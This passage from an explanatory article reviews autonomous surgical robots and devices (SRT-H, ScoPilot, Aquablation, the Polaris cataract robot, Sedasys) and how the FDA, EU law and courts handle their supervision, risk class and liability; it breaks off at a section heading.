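Yee and colleagues also compared 31 designs of their model in a simulator, and the results are a warning against judging such systems from recorded data. Developers commonly measure how far a model's movements differ from demonstrations it has not seen. As the team retrained more of the part of the model that interprets images, this error fell steadily from 0.152 to 0.142, but the share of simulated operations in which an instrument strained dangerously against its entry point rose from 6% to 69%. The design with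 the smallest error was one of the least safe. In the same simulator, GR00T-H, a much larger general model for medical robots, never closed the instrument's jaws on the tissue.

### How close this is to patients

Krieger called SRT-H a proof of concept that a robot can carry out a complex procedure "with such a high degree of robustness". His team's case rests partly on an expected shortage of surgeons. Hansen and colleagues cite a forecast that the United States will have about 20,000 too few general surgeons by 2030. SRT-H also runs on a type of robot that hospitals already own in the thousands, needs no markers on the tissue, and could in principle learn another operation from new recordings. *Artificial Intelligence in Minimally Invasive and Robotic Gastrointestinal Surgery*, a review from January 2026, is similarly favourable and argues that STAR's early results changed the question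 from whether autonomy is useful to where it is useful.

The shortage of surgeons is a stronger argument for future robots than for current ones. With SRT-H, a person still has to dissect the tissue, watch the robot and load the clips, and in Seoul the surgeon stood by for a half-minute operation. A robot saves a surgeon's time only when one surgeon can safely supervise several robots or leave the room, and none of these experiments tested either.

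The British robotic surgery specialist John McGrath called SRT-H's results impressive but said that clinical use was still a long way off, according to Newser's *Pig-Organ Trial Suggests AI Robot Surgeons Are Coming*. Dead organs do not breathe, move or bleed. In the Seoul experiment, Yee and colleagues trained their model for live rabbits both from scratch and from a version already trained on dead ones. The earlier training reduced errors when they used only a quarter of the live recordings, but it made little difference with half or more, and both versions passed the same tests throughout. If this holds for other operations, SRT-H's 18,000 demonstrations may be less useful in a live patient than one might expect from their number, and its developers may need to collect many of them again.

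Others doubt that success in one part of the body will transfer to another. According to the review of chest surgery, autonomy will probably come later there because the lungs move constantly and the largest blood vessels are close by. *From the operating room to the cloud*, a review from October 2026, describes the evidence for autonomous surgery as still mostly preclinical and predicts that surgeons will hand over well-defined tasks one at a time. Experts The Guardian consulted in 2025 thought human trials could begin within a decade.

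The sceptics have the stronger case on readiness, mainly because of the kinds of error these robots have learned to correct. SRT-H's recovery training covers missed grasps and misplaced instruments, which its developers describe as small, non-critical mistakes. It includes no demonstrations of controlling a bleeding artery or responding to a cut in the wrong duct, and although the model updates its instructions every three seconds, it cannot undo a cut. In the first trials on patients, the robot could therefore place the clips and stop, leaving the surgeon to inspect both tubes and make the cut. A surgeon can usually remove a clip from the wrong duct, but a severed duct needs another operation.

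## Robots that carry out a step on their own in patients today

STAR and SRT-H have operated only on animals or their organs, but a few robots already perform a single step of an operation on patients while the surgeon does the rest. Some point the camera, one cuts away prostate tissue, and the newest has done a small part of the carving inside the lens of the eye. The prostate robot has by far the best evidence.

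### Cameras that follow the instruments

In keyhole surgery, an assistant usually holds the camera, and the surgeon has to ask for each change of view. The early robot AESOP held the camera in the assistant's place. Newer robots can also work out where to point it.

Maestro, from the French-American company Moon Surgical, has two motorised arms that hold ordinary keyhole instruments. The surgeon moves a camera or instrument by its handle, and the arm holds it in place when the surgeon lets go. In March 2025 the FDA cleared an optional function called ScoPilot, which makes the camera follow the tip of an instrument the surgeon chooses. The software finds all the surgical tools in the video image, calculates how the picture shifts as the camera moves, and drives the arm to follow the chosen tip. It recognises tips with a machine-learning model that Moon Surgical froze before release, so it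 does not keep learning during operations. A later clearance added a plan for future changes to ScoPilot, according to Innolitics.

The surgeon turns ScoPilot on when it is useful and can still move the camera by hand. The motors have limits on speed, acceleration and torque, and brakes lock the arm if the power fails or the system detects a fault. Locking suits a camera because the surgeon still has a picture, even if it shows the wrong place.

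Moon Surgical tested ScoPilot on the bench, with users and in cadavers, and the FDA summary lists no trial in patients. The company also checked the software on videos that included instrument brands absent from its training data. MedPath's *Moon Surgical Secures FDA Clearance for AI-Powered ScoPilot on Maestro System* mentions more than 1,100 procedures with Maestro by the time of the clearance, but these provide evidence about the arms and little about the new function. The FDA accepted ScoPilot partly because an older camera holder, AutoLap, could already follow a tool.

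With MARS, a system from the Californian company Levita Magnetics, the surgeon attaches a small magnetic grasper to an organ, and a magnet outside the body pulls the organ out of the way. MassDevice reports that one robotic arm holds the outside magnet, which used to be an assistant's job, and the other holds the camera. On 8 September 2025, Ricardo Funke, chief of surgery at a clinic in Santiago, Chile, removed a gallbladder alone while software steered the camera, according to Reuters' *AI-guided cameras make solo surgery possible in step towards surgical automation* (2025).

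The title of the company's announcement, *Levita Magnetics Announces World's First AI-Guided Autonomous Surgery with MARS Platform* (Surgical Robotics Technology), is misleading because Funke did the surgery and only the camera was autonomous. One operation is also too few to show how often the camera loses track of the instruments.

When that happens, the surgeon should notice at once, because the surgeon is already watching the camera's picture to operate. Supervising the machine therefore takes no extra attention, which is rare. The error usually leaves the surgeon with a poor view for a few seconds. It could still injure the patient if the view shifts in the middle of a cut or the camera pushes against an organ, and a surgeon working alone has no assistant beside the patient who might see this first.

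### A water jet that follows the surgeon's outline

An enlarged prostate can squeeze the tube that carries urine out of the bladder. In the standard operation, transurethral resection of the prostate (TURP), the surgeon passes an instrument up this tube and cuts away the excess tissue with an electrically heated tool. Aquablation removes the tissue with a jet of water instead, using the AquaBeam robot made by PROCEPT BioRobotics.

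The surgeon inserts a probe through the same tube and locks it to a rigid arm on the bed. A second probe, in the rectum, gives a live ultrasound image of the prostate. The surgeon marks on this image the tissue to remove, leaving out the area around the ducts that carry semen. The robot then moves the jet through the marked region by itself. The surgeon watches the ultrasound and can interrupt the jet with a foot pedal. Afterward, the surgeon stops the bleeding by sealing vessels with an electric current or inflating a balloon against the raw surface.

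*Five-year outcomes for Aquablation therapy compared to TURP* (Gilling, Barber and colleagues, 2022) reports the main trial, WATER. The trial enrolled men aged 45 to 80 with prostates of 30 to 80 millilitres at 17 hospitals in four countries. It randomly assigned two men to Aquablation for every one assigned to TURP. For three years, neither the men nor the staff who assessed them knew which operation each man had had.

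| Outcome | Aquablation (116 men) | TURP (65 men) |
|---|---|---|
| Average time spent removing tissue | 4 minutes | 27 minutes |
| Average length of the whole procedure | 40 minutes | 36 minutes |
| Fall in symptom score after six months | 16.9 points | 15.1 points |
| Fall in symptom score after five years | 15.1 points | 13.2 points |
| Loss of ejaculation caused by the operation | 7% | 25% |
| Blood transfusions | 1 | 0 |
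| Another prostate operation within five years | 6 men | 1 man |
| New prostate medication within five years | 1 man | 7 men |

The symptom score runs from 0 to 35, and the men started at about 23, so both operations helped a great deal. The difference between them could easily be due to chance, but men with prostates of 50 millilitres or more improved by 3.5 points more with Aquablation. A later article, *Aquablation versus TURP* (2023), focuses on these larger prostates, but it uses data from the same trial, so it does not independently confirm the finding.

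The clearest benefit of Aquablation was in ejaculation, which stayed close to its starting level for five years, while men who had TURP scored an average of 2.7 points lower on a 15-point scale. Erections did not change significantly in either group. On the trial's main safety measure, 26% of men had complications after Aquablation and 42% after TURP, a difference almost entirely due to ejaculation problems. Complications serious enough to need drugs, a transfusion or another procedure affected 20% of the Aquablation group and 23% of the TURP group.

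Bleeding is a concern with a tool that cuts without heat, because heat seals blood vessels as it cuts. One transfusion among 116 men is reassuring, but the trial required men to stop taking blood thinners before surgery, so it provides little evidence about patients who cannot safely stop.

Gilling and colleagues also report that the risk of needing further treatment was 51% lower after Aquablation. This figure combines men who started a drug with men who had a second operation. Most of the men treated again after TURP only started medication, whereas nearly all of those treated again after Aquablation had more surgery. Second operations were slightly less common after TURP, but so few men needed one that this difference could also be due to chance.

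PROCEPT paid for the trial, and six of the 15 authors have or had consulting agreements with the company. The masking and an independent committee that judged complications make bias less likely. Follow-up was weaker in the last two years because of the pandemic. In WATER II, a second study with no comparison group, 101 men with prostates of 80 to 150 millilitres had Aquablation, and 96.3% had avoided a second procedure after five years, according to AUANews.

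WATER is good evidence for Aquablation as a whole, but it cannot show how much of the benefit comes from autonomy. Gilling and colleagues attribute the loss of ejaculation after TURP to heat, and a surgeon who steered a water jet by hand would avoid heat too. One hint that automatic cutting helps is that results did not vary noticeably between hospitals, although 14 of the 17 had never used Aquablation before the trial. One would expect this if the robot cuts the same way whoever is supervising. The surgeon still draws the outline, however, and the jet will remove any tissue wrongly included in it.

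### Ten cataract patients in El Salvador

In a cataract operation, the surgeon makes a small cut in the eye, opens the capsule around the clouded lens, breaks up the lens with an ultrasound probe, sucks out the pieces and puts an artificial lens in the capsule. The back of the capsule is a few thousandths of a millimetre thick, and surgeons take great care not to tear it.

Horizon Surgical Systems, which grew out of research at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), built a robot called Polaris for this operation. The surgeon sits at a console with a 3D screen that shows the camera picture and can also show live cross-sections of the eye from optical coherence tomography (OCT), which measures reflected light. Software identifies the tissues in these images and guides the robot's arms. According to Krader's *The Robotic Revolution in Cataract Surgery*, the company's chief executive,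 Jean-Pierre Hubschman, said in 2023 that the aim was for the system to propose a path, the surgeon to approve it, and the robot to carry it out.

The first patients got much less autonomy than that. In October 2025 Uday Devgan, a cataract surgeon from Los Angeles, used Polaris on ten people at a clinic in San Salvador, one eye each. Krader, in *A New Era in Cataract Surgery*, reports that Devgan fully controlled the robot in five operations and combined control with supervision in the other five. Waltz, a colleague brought in to help with safety, told EyeWorld (2026) that in the combined operations the surgeon still did most of the work at the controls, but the team let the robot do "a little bit of sculpting", which means carving into the lens before breaking it up. According to Hillman (2026), in *ASCRS symposium covers robotic surgery*, Devgan later showed colleagues video of parts of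 the surgery that he had watched without controlling the robot. Neither account includes any other step the robot did alone, or how long it worked alone.

Sculpting was a sensible step to automate first. The surgeon removes the whole lens anyway, so a groove slightly to one side does no harm, though one that is too deep can go through the capsule.

Horizon announced on 8 October 2025 that all ten operations had succeeded without adverse events, according to UCLA Samueli's *UCLA Research Leads to World's First Robotic-Assisted Cataract Surgery*. The trial is supposed to count adverse events in the eye over 12 weeks, but no patient could have been followed for much more than two weeks by then, because the first enrolment was on 23 September, according to the trial's registration, reproduced in Syfrah (2025). Devgan repeated Horizon's claim about three months after the operations. Quesada, the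 ophthalmologist who screened the patients and looked after them afterwards, told EyeWorld that they had 20/20 or 20/25 vision and that all ten operations were "perfect".

In Ophthalmology 360's *Meet the team behind the world's first robotic cataract surgery*, however, Devgan describes a prolapsed iris (one that bulges out of place) and a badly positioned artificial lens, and says he corrected both with the robot. He does not say whether the robot had been working alone in either case. Surgeons also meet such problems in ordinary cataract operations, and a trial may reasonably not count them if the patient comes to no harm.

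Ten patients would be too few to show that the robot is safe, even if nothing had gone wrong. By the calculation used earlier for SRT-H, ten successes are compatible with a failure rate as high as 26%. For the five operations in which the robot did part of the work, the upper limit is 45%.

They were also easy patients to operate on. Horizon Surgical Systems' *An Early Feasibility, Prospective, Single-Arm Study of the Polaris System* restricts the trial to people with uncomplicated cataracts, clear corneas and pupils that open wide, and it specifies general anaesthesia. Most people have cataract surgery awake, with the eye numbed, and may move without warning. John Hovanesian, who chaired the session that Hillman describes, listed unexpected movement among the problems these robots still have to handle. General anaesthesia avoids that problem in a trial, but few older people would accept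 it for an operation that takes minutes with the eye numbed.

Nearly everyone who has described the results is connected to the project. Devgan is an investor and stockholder in Horizon, according to The Ophthalmologist's *Robotic Surgery* (2025). Hubschman runs the company, Waltz and Quesada worked on the trial, and Hovanesian also declares a tie to Horizon. The company sponsors the trial and states in the registration that it will not share individual patients' data. This is a reason to discount some of the enthusiasm. For example, Devgan and Hubschman have put a human surgeon's best precision at 30, 40 and 80 thousandths of a millimetre at different times, always to show how much better the robot is.

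The trial is meant to include 30 patients, but it had included only ten by June 2026, when the French surgical academy heard a presentation on the robot (*Cataract Surgery*, 2026). By then Horizon had improved the software that recognises tissue, made the machine smaller and added a second arm that works inside the eye. Because of these changes, results from the next patients can't simply be added to those from the first ten. Polaris does not have FDA approval, and the company is planning an American study.

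A competitor has since treated more patients with less autonomy. Knutsson (2026), in *Robot performs 26 cataract surgeries with surgeon control*, reports that ForSight Robotics' JASPER had completed 26 cataract operations by August 2026. The surgeon controlled the robot in all of them and never had to finish by hand. Boris Malyugin, a surgeon who consults for ForSight, told EyeWorld that he expects surgeons to control such robots closely at first and hand over more later. Horizon also started with close surgeon control, but began handing over control after five patients.

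### What makes a step suitable

The three kinds of machine have little in common mechanically, but the steps their makers chose to automate are alike in several ways.

| | Following with the camera | Removing prostate tissue | Sculpting the lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the machine may act | It moves only the camera | Inside the surgeon's outline | Inside the lens |
| What the surgeon sees | The camera's own picture | Live ultrasound | 3D video and OCT |
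| Time working alone | As long as the surgeon wants | About 4 minutes | Not published |
| Likely harm from an error | A poor view | Loss of healthy tissue | A torn capsule |
| When the surgeon takes over | At any time | When the jet has finished, to stop the bleeding | Before the next stage of lens removal |

A bounded region helps because a surgeon can check one outline before the machine starts, which is much easier than judging each movement as it happens. But Robodoc's approved region did not protect the muscle beside it, because the plan showed only bone. The images therefore have to show the tissue both inside and next to the region, and be live if that tissue can move.

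Only the camera's errors are fully reversible. A surgeon cannot put back removed prostate tissue or fully repair a torn capsule. In these two steps, most of the tissue within reach is tissue the surgeon wants to remove, which limits the damage, so an error is serious only near the edge. Cutting a duct lacks this protection because the correct structure and the wrong one may lie side by side.

When a step has a clear end, the surgeon can judge the result while nothing is moving. Chang, a cataract surgeon, suggested to EyeWorld that the surgeon might confirm that the robot had completed each major step properly before allowing the next. He also imagined one surgeon overseeing several robots at once. That arrangement would work only if nothing urgent happened between confirmations, or if urgent problems never arose in two patients at the same time. Devgan told Krader that the supervisor might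 even be a few thousand miles away. At present, he deals with a serious problem by walking over to the patient and finishing by hand, so a distant supervisor would need another cataract surgeon in the room.

Inside the eye, even a surgeon sitting beside the patient may be too slow. Ignoring the distance the instrument needs to stop, the highest speed at which somebody can still prevent contact is:

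speed = distance to the capsule ÷ reaction time

Devgan gives his own reaction time as up to 200 milliseconds and the robot's as about 20. If the tip is 0.05 mm from the capsule, he can prevent contact only if it is moving no faster than 0.25 mm a second:

0.05 mm ÷ 0.2 s = 0.25 mm/s

The robot could reach 2.5 mm a second. Its quick reactions are an advantage when it works correctly, but if it makes a mistake, the surgeon has to catch it with slower human reactions.

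Devgan proposes a programmed limit that stops the instrument from coming within a set distance of the capsule. He suggested 0.05 mm in one interview, and Hillman reports that he described a limit of 0.005 mm. At the smaller distance, the robot would also have to slow to 0.25 mm a second. The limit would act as an interlock, but it would depend on the OCT measuring the capsule's position correctly. If the same measurement also guided the cutting, one error could both misdirect the instrument and prevent the limit from stopping it.

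## How the FDA decides what a surgical robot may do alone

Most surgical robots that the FDA has cleared do nothing alone. In a 2024 review, Lee and colleagues screened 37,981 records from the agency's databases and identified 49 robots. They rated each one on their Levels of Autonomy in Surgical Robotics (LASR) scale, which runs from 1 to 5.

| LASR level | Robots | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 1, robot assistance | 42 | 86% |
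| 2, task autonomy | 4 | 8% |
| 3, conditional autonomy | 3 | 6% |
| 4 and 5, high and full autonomy | 0 | 0% |

The FDA recognised only two of the 49 as using machine learning, although more of the manufacturers advertised it.

### Why the same robot can be at two levels

Yang and colleagues would place teleoperated robots such as da Vinci, which only copy the surgeon's hand movements, at Level 0. LASR has no Level 0, so its lowest level includes both these robots and robots like Mako, which physically resist the surgeon at a boundary.

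Either scale works if used consistently, but mixing them creates a false trend. A reader of the 2017 editorial and then the 2024 review might think that teleoperated robots had risen from Level 0 to Level 1, even though the surgeon was still making every movement. LASR can also hide a real change. If Intuitive gave da Vinci software boundaries like Mako's, the robot would move up a level on the older scale but stay at the same level on LASR.

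Sources disagree just as much about Level 4. *Surgery 4.0* puts bone milling and laser eye surgery there. In laser eye surgery, the surgeon sets the parameters and the laser then reshapes the cornea in a programmed sequence. By that standard, surgeons have used Level 4 machines for years. Yang and colleagues reserve Level 4 for robots that make medical decisions, which excludes a laser that follows the surgeon's settings.

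The numbers can also change meaning when other papers repeat them. *Artificial Intelligence in Oncologic Thoracic Surgery* gives the same 86% and 6%, but describes the Level 3 robots as able to suture or manipulate tissue. One of the three mills bone and another harvests hair follicles, but that description could lead a reader to think that robots already sew up patients by themselves.

A better measure of the trend would apply one scale to each year's clearances and rate each function separately instead of the whole robot. *The robotic PIANO* recommends describing autonomy by function and distinguishes between gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. With ScoPilot on, for example, no single level describes Maestro, because it steers the camera by itself while its other arm only holds an instrument where the surgeon left it.

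### When autonomy changes the risk class

The FDA classifies devices by risk as Class I (low), Class II (moderate) or Class III (high). A robot's level of autonomy can affect its class but does not determine it. To get 510(k) clearance, a device must have the same intended use as its predicate, the legally marketed device it is compared with, and any new technology must not raise different questions of safety and effectiveness. A robot that starts cutting by itself may well raise a different question, such as whether the surgeon can stop it in time.

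This is the background to Agler's warning that a Class II device may need premarket approval once it has autonomous functions. Premarket approval can take much longer than 510(k) clearance. In the survey that Yang and colleagues cite, 510(k) devices took an average of 10 months from first filing to clearance, and devices with premarket approval took 54 months from first contact with the FDA to market. The two figures are not strictly comparable because the second is measured from an earlier point, but a small company might not survive the longer wait.

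So far, autonomy has not usually had this effect. All seven robots above Level 1 in Lee and colleagues' review reached the market through 510(k) or De Novo, and ScoPilot later got 510(k) clearance too. The review concentrated on those routes, however, so it could have missed a robot with premarket approval. Manufacturers have a good reason to keep a step in which the surgeon approves the plan, because it makes a new robot look more like its predecessors. That step protects patients only if the surgeon can really judge the plan, as with an outline drawn on a live image of the prostate. A confirmation button that surgeons press out of habit would look similar in an application.

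Agler's presentation, given in August 2026 to an audience interested in military medicine, lists six risks of autonomy:

- The machine may carry out an error before the user can interrupt it.
- It may harm the patient directly, for example through uncontrolled bleeding or the wrong dose of a drug.
- Users may reject its advice or actions even when they are sound, and so lose the benefit.
- It may fail to adapt to unusual anatomy or a change in the patient's condition.
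- Clinicians may defer to it when it is wrong.
- Users may lose track of what the patient or the device is doing, and so be slower to step in.

Four of the six depend on how a person responds to the machine, so a manufacturer cannot measure them by testing the robot alone on a bench. Agler's suggested remedies include bench tests, animal studies and algorithm validation, but also human factors testing, in which typical users work with the device under realistic conditions. For a supervised robot, this testing should include faults that the participants do not expect, because a surgeon who knows that an error is coming in the next ten minutes supervises much better than one who has watched 200 uneventful operations.

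One benefit Agler mentions is bringing specialised care to remote places and military bases that have no expert clinician. This is a strong reason to want autonomy, but it conflicts with relying on supervision for safety, because the places that would gain most have nobody qualified to supervise.

The FDA has begun to consider directly rating how independently a device acts. In August 2026 it published a discussion paper on generative AI in medical devices. According to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), the agency proposes rating risk on two axes, one of which runs from giving information, through telling the user what to do, to acting under supervision and then fully autonomously. The paper does not change policy. The law firm Covington (2026) says it is unclear how the ratings would correspond to Classes I to III, or what testing each rating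 would require.

European law links autonomy to risk class more explicitly. Under Rule 22 of the EU's Medical Device Regulation (2017), a treatment device falls into the highest class if it has a built-in diagnostic function that largely determines how it treats the patient. The rule gives closed-loop systems and automated defibrillators as examples. It might also cover a robot that decided from its own images where to cut, but probably not one that follows the surgeon's outline. Private organisations called notified bodies assess these devices, rather than a government agency, much as a testing company in Cologne certified Robodoc. The EU's AI Act (2024) also requires makers of high-risk AI to design it so that supervisors can stop it and stay alert to automation bias, but these duties did not yet apply to medical devices in late 2026.

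### The draft guidance of September 2026

The FDA published draft guidance on robotically assisted surgical devices on 24 September 2026, according to the agency's log of device announcements, *CDRH New* (2026). Guidance does not bind manufacturers, but it sets out the evidence reviewers expect. An article by the insurer Medmarc, *FDA Moves into Oversight for Current, Future Robotic Surgical Systems* (2026), describes the draft as apparently the agency's first formal guidance on the subject, more than thirty years after surgical robots arrived.

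Kelly (2026), in *FDA issues draft guidance for surgical robots*, reports that the 50-page draft sets out criteria for stability and latency, control of the instruments' motion and position, the surgeon's view, software, wireless technology, cybersecurity, sterilisation, clinical data, labelling and training. The FDA had finalised separate guidance on human factors by July.

Latency is the delay between the surgeon's movement and the robot's. If the surgeon's hand moves at 50 mm a second and the delay is 0.2 seconds, an instrument without motion scaling travels another 10 mm after the hand stops:

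50 mm/s × 0.2 s = 10 mm

The stop button on an autonomous robot would have the same problem, because any delay in the robot's response adds to the surgeon's reaction time.

But the draft does not cover autonomous robots. Medmarc reports that it applies to teleoperated systems under the direct control or supervision of a qualified practitioner. It also excludes remote teleoperation, in which the console is outside the patient's operating room, though the FDA notes that some of the advice may be relevant to both excluded categories. The scope is unclear for AquaBeam, which removes tissue by itself while a surgeon supervises. It could be included as a supervised system or excluded as an autonomous one.

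The FDA has called these devices "robotically-assisted" since at least 2015, when it explained in a discussion paper reproduced by FDAnews (2015) that it used the term because none on the market performed minimally invasive surgical tasks autonomously. Starting with these devices makes sense because they do nearly all robotic operations, and a robot that follows a surgeon's hand badly would also follow its own software badly. Until the FDA issues guidance on autonomy, a company has to work out the requirements with the agency's reviewers case by case. Agler urges manufacturers to ask early, and the agency aims to give written feedback within 70 days.

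AdvaMed, the main trade association for device makers, asked the FDA in November to make the draft "more risk based and less prescriptive", according to Targeted News Service. Industry and patient groups asked the FDA to limit the cybersecurity requirements, align the draft with its other guidance, and answer questions about animal testing and simulation, according to *Key groups ask FDA for limits, flexibility in robotic surgery device guidance* from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists.

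The request about simulation has some merit, because the Seoul team's simulator exposed dangerous designs that recorded data had not revealed, without hurting any animals. The case for limiting cybersecurity requirements is weaker now that a manufacturer can change a robot's settings over a network, as Intuitive can with da Vinci 5.

Basing requirements on risk is sensible in principle, but people have to agree on which robots are risky. Guzman, Marwaha and colleagues propose three tiers in *Regulating Digital Surgery to Balance Safety and Innovation*, a draft white paper for the surgeons' society SAGES. They put ScoPilot in the middle tier and would require randomised trials for the highest. The highest tier includes any device that can start an irreversible action independently, but also Versius, whose every movement the surgeon controls. Semi-autonomous devices appear in both the middle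 and highest tiers, so a manufacturer could reasonably argue for the middle tier and a cautious reviewer for the highest.

Guzman and colleagues also want regulators to judge these devices by patient outcomes as well as technical measures such as accuracy. How long to follow patients is already in dispute. The FDA has warned that it cleared surgical robots based on about 30 days of follow-up and has not evaluated them on cancer outcomes such as survival or recurrence. FDA Law Blog's *FDA Issues Unsupported Safety Warning Regarding Surgical Robots for Cancer Treatment* replies that it is "well out of bounds" for the agency to regulate a surgical tool by long-term results, which depend on many things besides the robot.

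The blog's argument is reasonable for tools that only follow the surgeon's hand, although 30 days would have been too short to detect the lower rate of cancer recurrence after robotic surgery in the REAL trial. The argument gets weaker as robots do more. If a robot decided how much tissue to remove around a tumour, the recurrence rate would partly reflect the quality of its decisions.

The FDA intends to finish the guidance soon. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) lists it among the agency's top priorities for the fiscal year ending in September 2027.

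### The workshop on autonomy and remote surgery

The FDA held a public workshop on 2 and 3 December 2026 on the issues the draft leaves out. Medmarc lists the topics as terminology, technical considerations, likely benefits and risks, and future policy, including for robots still in development. The agency invited manufacturers, clinicians, patients and the public. One aim was to better understand users' experience, according to FDA's *Evaluating Benefit-Risk in Robotic Medical Devices with Autonomous or Remote Teleoperation Capabilities* (2026).

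The number of authorised robots depends on terminology. RAPS's *FDA robotic medical device workshop focuses on safety and promise of autonomous* reports that the FDA has authorised more than 50 robotic systems. Lee and colleagues found 49 from 2015 to 2023 alone, so the agency is probably using a narrower definition or counting several versions of a robot as one system.

Remote surgery needs at least a little autonomy, even when a surgeon in another city controls every movement, because the robot has to respond without instructions if the connection fails. Holding still is usually safest, but not if the instrument is gripping a bleeding vessel that somebody needs to reach, so a qualified person also needs to be beside the patient.

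The most important disagreement for the FDA's next step is about what evidence to require. AdvaMed wants fewer fixed requirements even for robots that surgeons control, while Guzman and colleagues want randomised trials before autonomous systems reach the market. Trials would be the better choice for a robot that cuts, because trials of Robodoc and Aquablation revealed a lot about those partly automated operations, but they would be excessive for a robot that moves a camera and occasionally points it the wrong way.

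Medmarc reports that ARPA-H, a research agency in the same federal department as the FDA, announced up to $175.3 million over five years for autonomous surgical robots, which the FDA's rules will have to cover. Some of these robots would treat strokes from inside the blood vessels.

### Who is liable when a supervised robot errs

Suppose a robot like AquaBeam removes healthy tissue and the patient sues. The claim is for medical negligence if the surgeon drew the outline in the wrong place, or for a defective product if the jet left the outline. The hospital may be liable if it let somebody supervise the robot without proper training, and the manufacturer may be liable if it never warned the hospital that training was necessary, as in the Taylor case. A separate company may have written the software that interprets the images. Guzman and colleagues say current rules do not make clear how a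 device maker and a software developer should divide responsibility for performance, safety monitoring and reporting of adverse events.

Having a supervisor complicates all of these claims, because the manufacturer can argue that the surgeon should have stopped the robot. The surgeon does share the blame if the screen showed the jet heading for the wrong tissue and there were ten seconds to press the pedal. But if there was only half a second, or the screen showed nothing wrong, blaming the surgeon would punish someone who could not have prevented the injury and give the manufacturer less reason to fix the robot.

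A court can tell these cases apart only if it has a record of what the robot did and what the surgeon saw. TruDi could not archive patient data at the time of the two strokes, and one of the patients initially did not know whom to blame. Requiring every robot with autonomous functions to keep such a record would cost little compared with a clinical trial.

The route to market also affects who can be sued. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that premarket approval shields a manufacturer from most state-law claims that its device was unsafe, unless the manufacturer broke FDA requirements. Manufacturers generally don't have this protection for devices cleared through 510(k). If autonomy moves a robot into Class III, the FDA will review it more strictly before it goes on sale, but patients may find it harder to sue the manufacturer afterwards. That would leave the surgeon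 and the hospital as the obvious defendants, even though the robot had taken over more of the surgeon's work.

### Licensing a robot like a surgeon

Yang and colleagues identified a gap in FDA oversight that stricter device reviews would not close. The FDA regulates medical devices but not the practice of medicine, and they argue that a Level 5 robot, and possibly a Level 4 one, would be a device that also practises medicine. The FDA can judge whether a robot's arm goes where its software sends it, but deciding whether the robot should operate on a frail 85-year-old is a medical judgement, and the agency does not license the doctors who make such judgements now.

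One proposal is for the FDA to certify that the robot's design is safe, and for the medical profession to license or certify the "robotic surgeon", as it does human surgeons. Surgeons know which decisions cause trouble in an operation, so the profession would at least examine the robot on those decisions. A licence could also be limited to one procedure, as hospitals already decide which operations each surgeon may perform.

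Licensing a robot differs from licensing a surgeon because a software update can change every copy of the robot overnight, whereas examiners can assume that a surgeon who passes in June will operate in much the same way in July. The FDA already lets manufacturers submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes future changes to a device, how the manufacturer will test them and what they might affect. A robot's licence would need a similar plan, or would have to apply to only one version of the software.

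The other difference is that a bad rule in a robot's software could harm patients in every hospital that uses it, whereas a surgeon's bad habit harms only that surgeon's patients. But shared software could also let a licensing body detect problems much sooner than it could with a single surgeon, provided that hospitals report them. If 50 hospitals each report 20 operations with the same version, the body has evidence from 1,000 operations.

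Supervision under such a licence could loosen in stages, as it does for a trainee. If an AI system prescribed acne creams to new patients, for example, a physician might approve every prescription for the first 100 patients, review prescriptions after they were issued for the next 400, and then check a sample each week.

By the calculation used earlier for SRT-H, 100 prescriptions without a serious error would rule out an error rate above about 3%, and 500 would rule out one above about 0.6%. This assumes that the physician catches every error, which becomes less likely after dozens of good prescriptions in a row. The weekly samples would be less sensitive. If the physician checked 20 prescriptions a week and 1% of all prescriptions were wrong, the chance of finding at least one error in a given week would be

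1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 18%

so it would take five or six weeks on average to find the first one. For acne cream this would probably be acceptable, because a patient with a rash can stop using it.

Only the first stage of this schedule would suit a robot that cuts. A surgeon could approve each plan and watch each operation for the first 100 patients, but if surgeons reviewed the next 400 operations only afterwards, they would discover a severed bile duct when the patient was already ill. The later stages could work for steps that surgeons can easily reverse, such as moving a camera. For cutting, the surgeon would have to keep approving every plan, however many operations had gone well.

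## Sedasys: a sedation machine meant to need fewer anaesthetists

The FDA has already tried to loosen supervision in stages, with Sedasys, a machine that gave patients a sedative. In 2013 it approved the machine, from Johnson & Johnson's subsidiary Ethicon, on condition that an anaesthetist was on site. The agency planned to reconsider this condition after two further studies. Ethicon withdrew Sedasys less than three years after the approval.

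Ethicon designed Sedasys for colonoscopy, in which a gastroenterologist passes a camera through the bowel, and for gastroscopy, which examines the stomach. In America, either a nurse working under the gastroenterologist had usually sedated the patient with midazolam and an opioid painkiller, or an anaesthetist (a specialist doctor or nurse) had used propofol. Midazolam and opioids wear off slowly, while propofol takes effect in under a minute and wears off within about eight minutes. Propofol's American label reserves it for people trained in general anaesthesia, because a little too much can stop a patient's breathing. With Sedasys, the gastroenterologist's team could give propofol without an anaesthetist.

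### How the machine controlled the dose

FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data (SSED)* (2013) describes the process roughly as follows.

1. The team attached sensors for blood oxygen, heart rhythm, blood pressure and breathing, and gave the patient a handset.
2. A clinician entered a dose rate, which could not start above 75 micrograms per kilogram per minute. The machine worked out an opening dose from the patient's weight, infused it over three minutes and then continued at the chosen rate.
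3. From time to time a computerised voice asked the patient to squeeze the handset, which also vibrated. The patient's responses limited how far a clinician could raise the rate.
4. If blood oxygen fell to 92% or breathing slowed, the machine sounded a yellow alarm and paused the drug. Once the alarm cleared, it restarted the drug by itself at a lower rate.
5. If oxygen fell to 85% or breathing stopped, it sounded a red alarm and stopped the drug until a clinician restarted it.

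Sedasys also gave oxygen through the nose and mouth, and automatically increased the flow when the patient's oxygen level dropped. An interlock prevented it from giving propofol without an oxygen supply.

Sedasys could lower the dose of propofol by itself, but only a clinician could raise it, and the clinician had to wait three minutes between increases. This division is sensible because too much propofol can kill a patient, while too little leaves them uncomfortable.

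There was one large gap in this protection. If the patient seemed to be in pain, a clinician could press a button for an extra 0.25 mg per kilogram. For a 70 kg patient at the highest starting rate, that compares with the normal infusion as follows:

0.25 mg/kg × 70 kg = 17.5 mg

17.5 mg ÷ 5.25 mg per minute ≈ 3.3 minutes of infusion

The pump delivered this in about 14 seconds. The machine enforced a 90-second wait between extra doses, but after a warning it would give one even during a red alarm. In the main trial, staff used the button in 77% of colonoscopies, and the extra doses made up 27% of the propofol they gave.

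### Less low oxygen, but as many pauses in breathing

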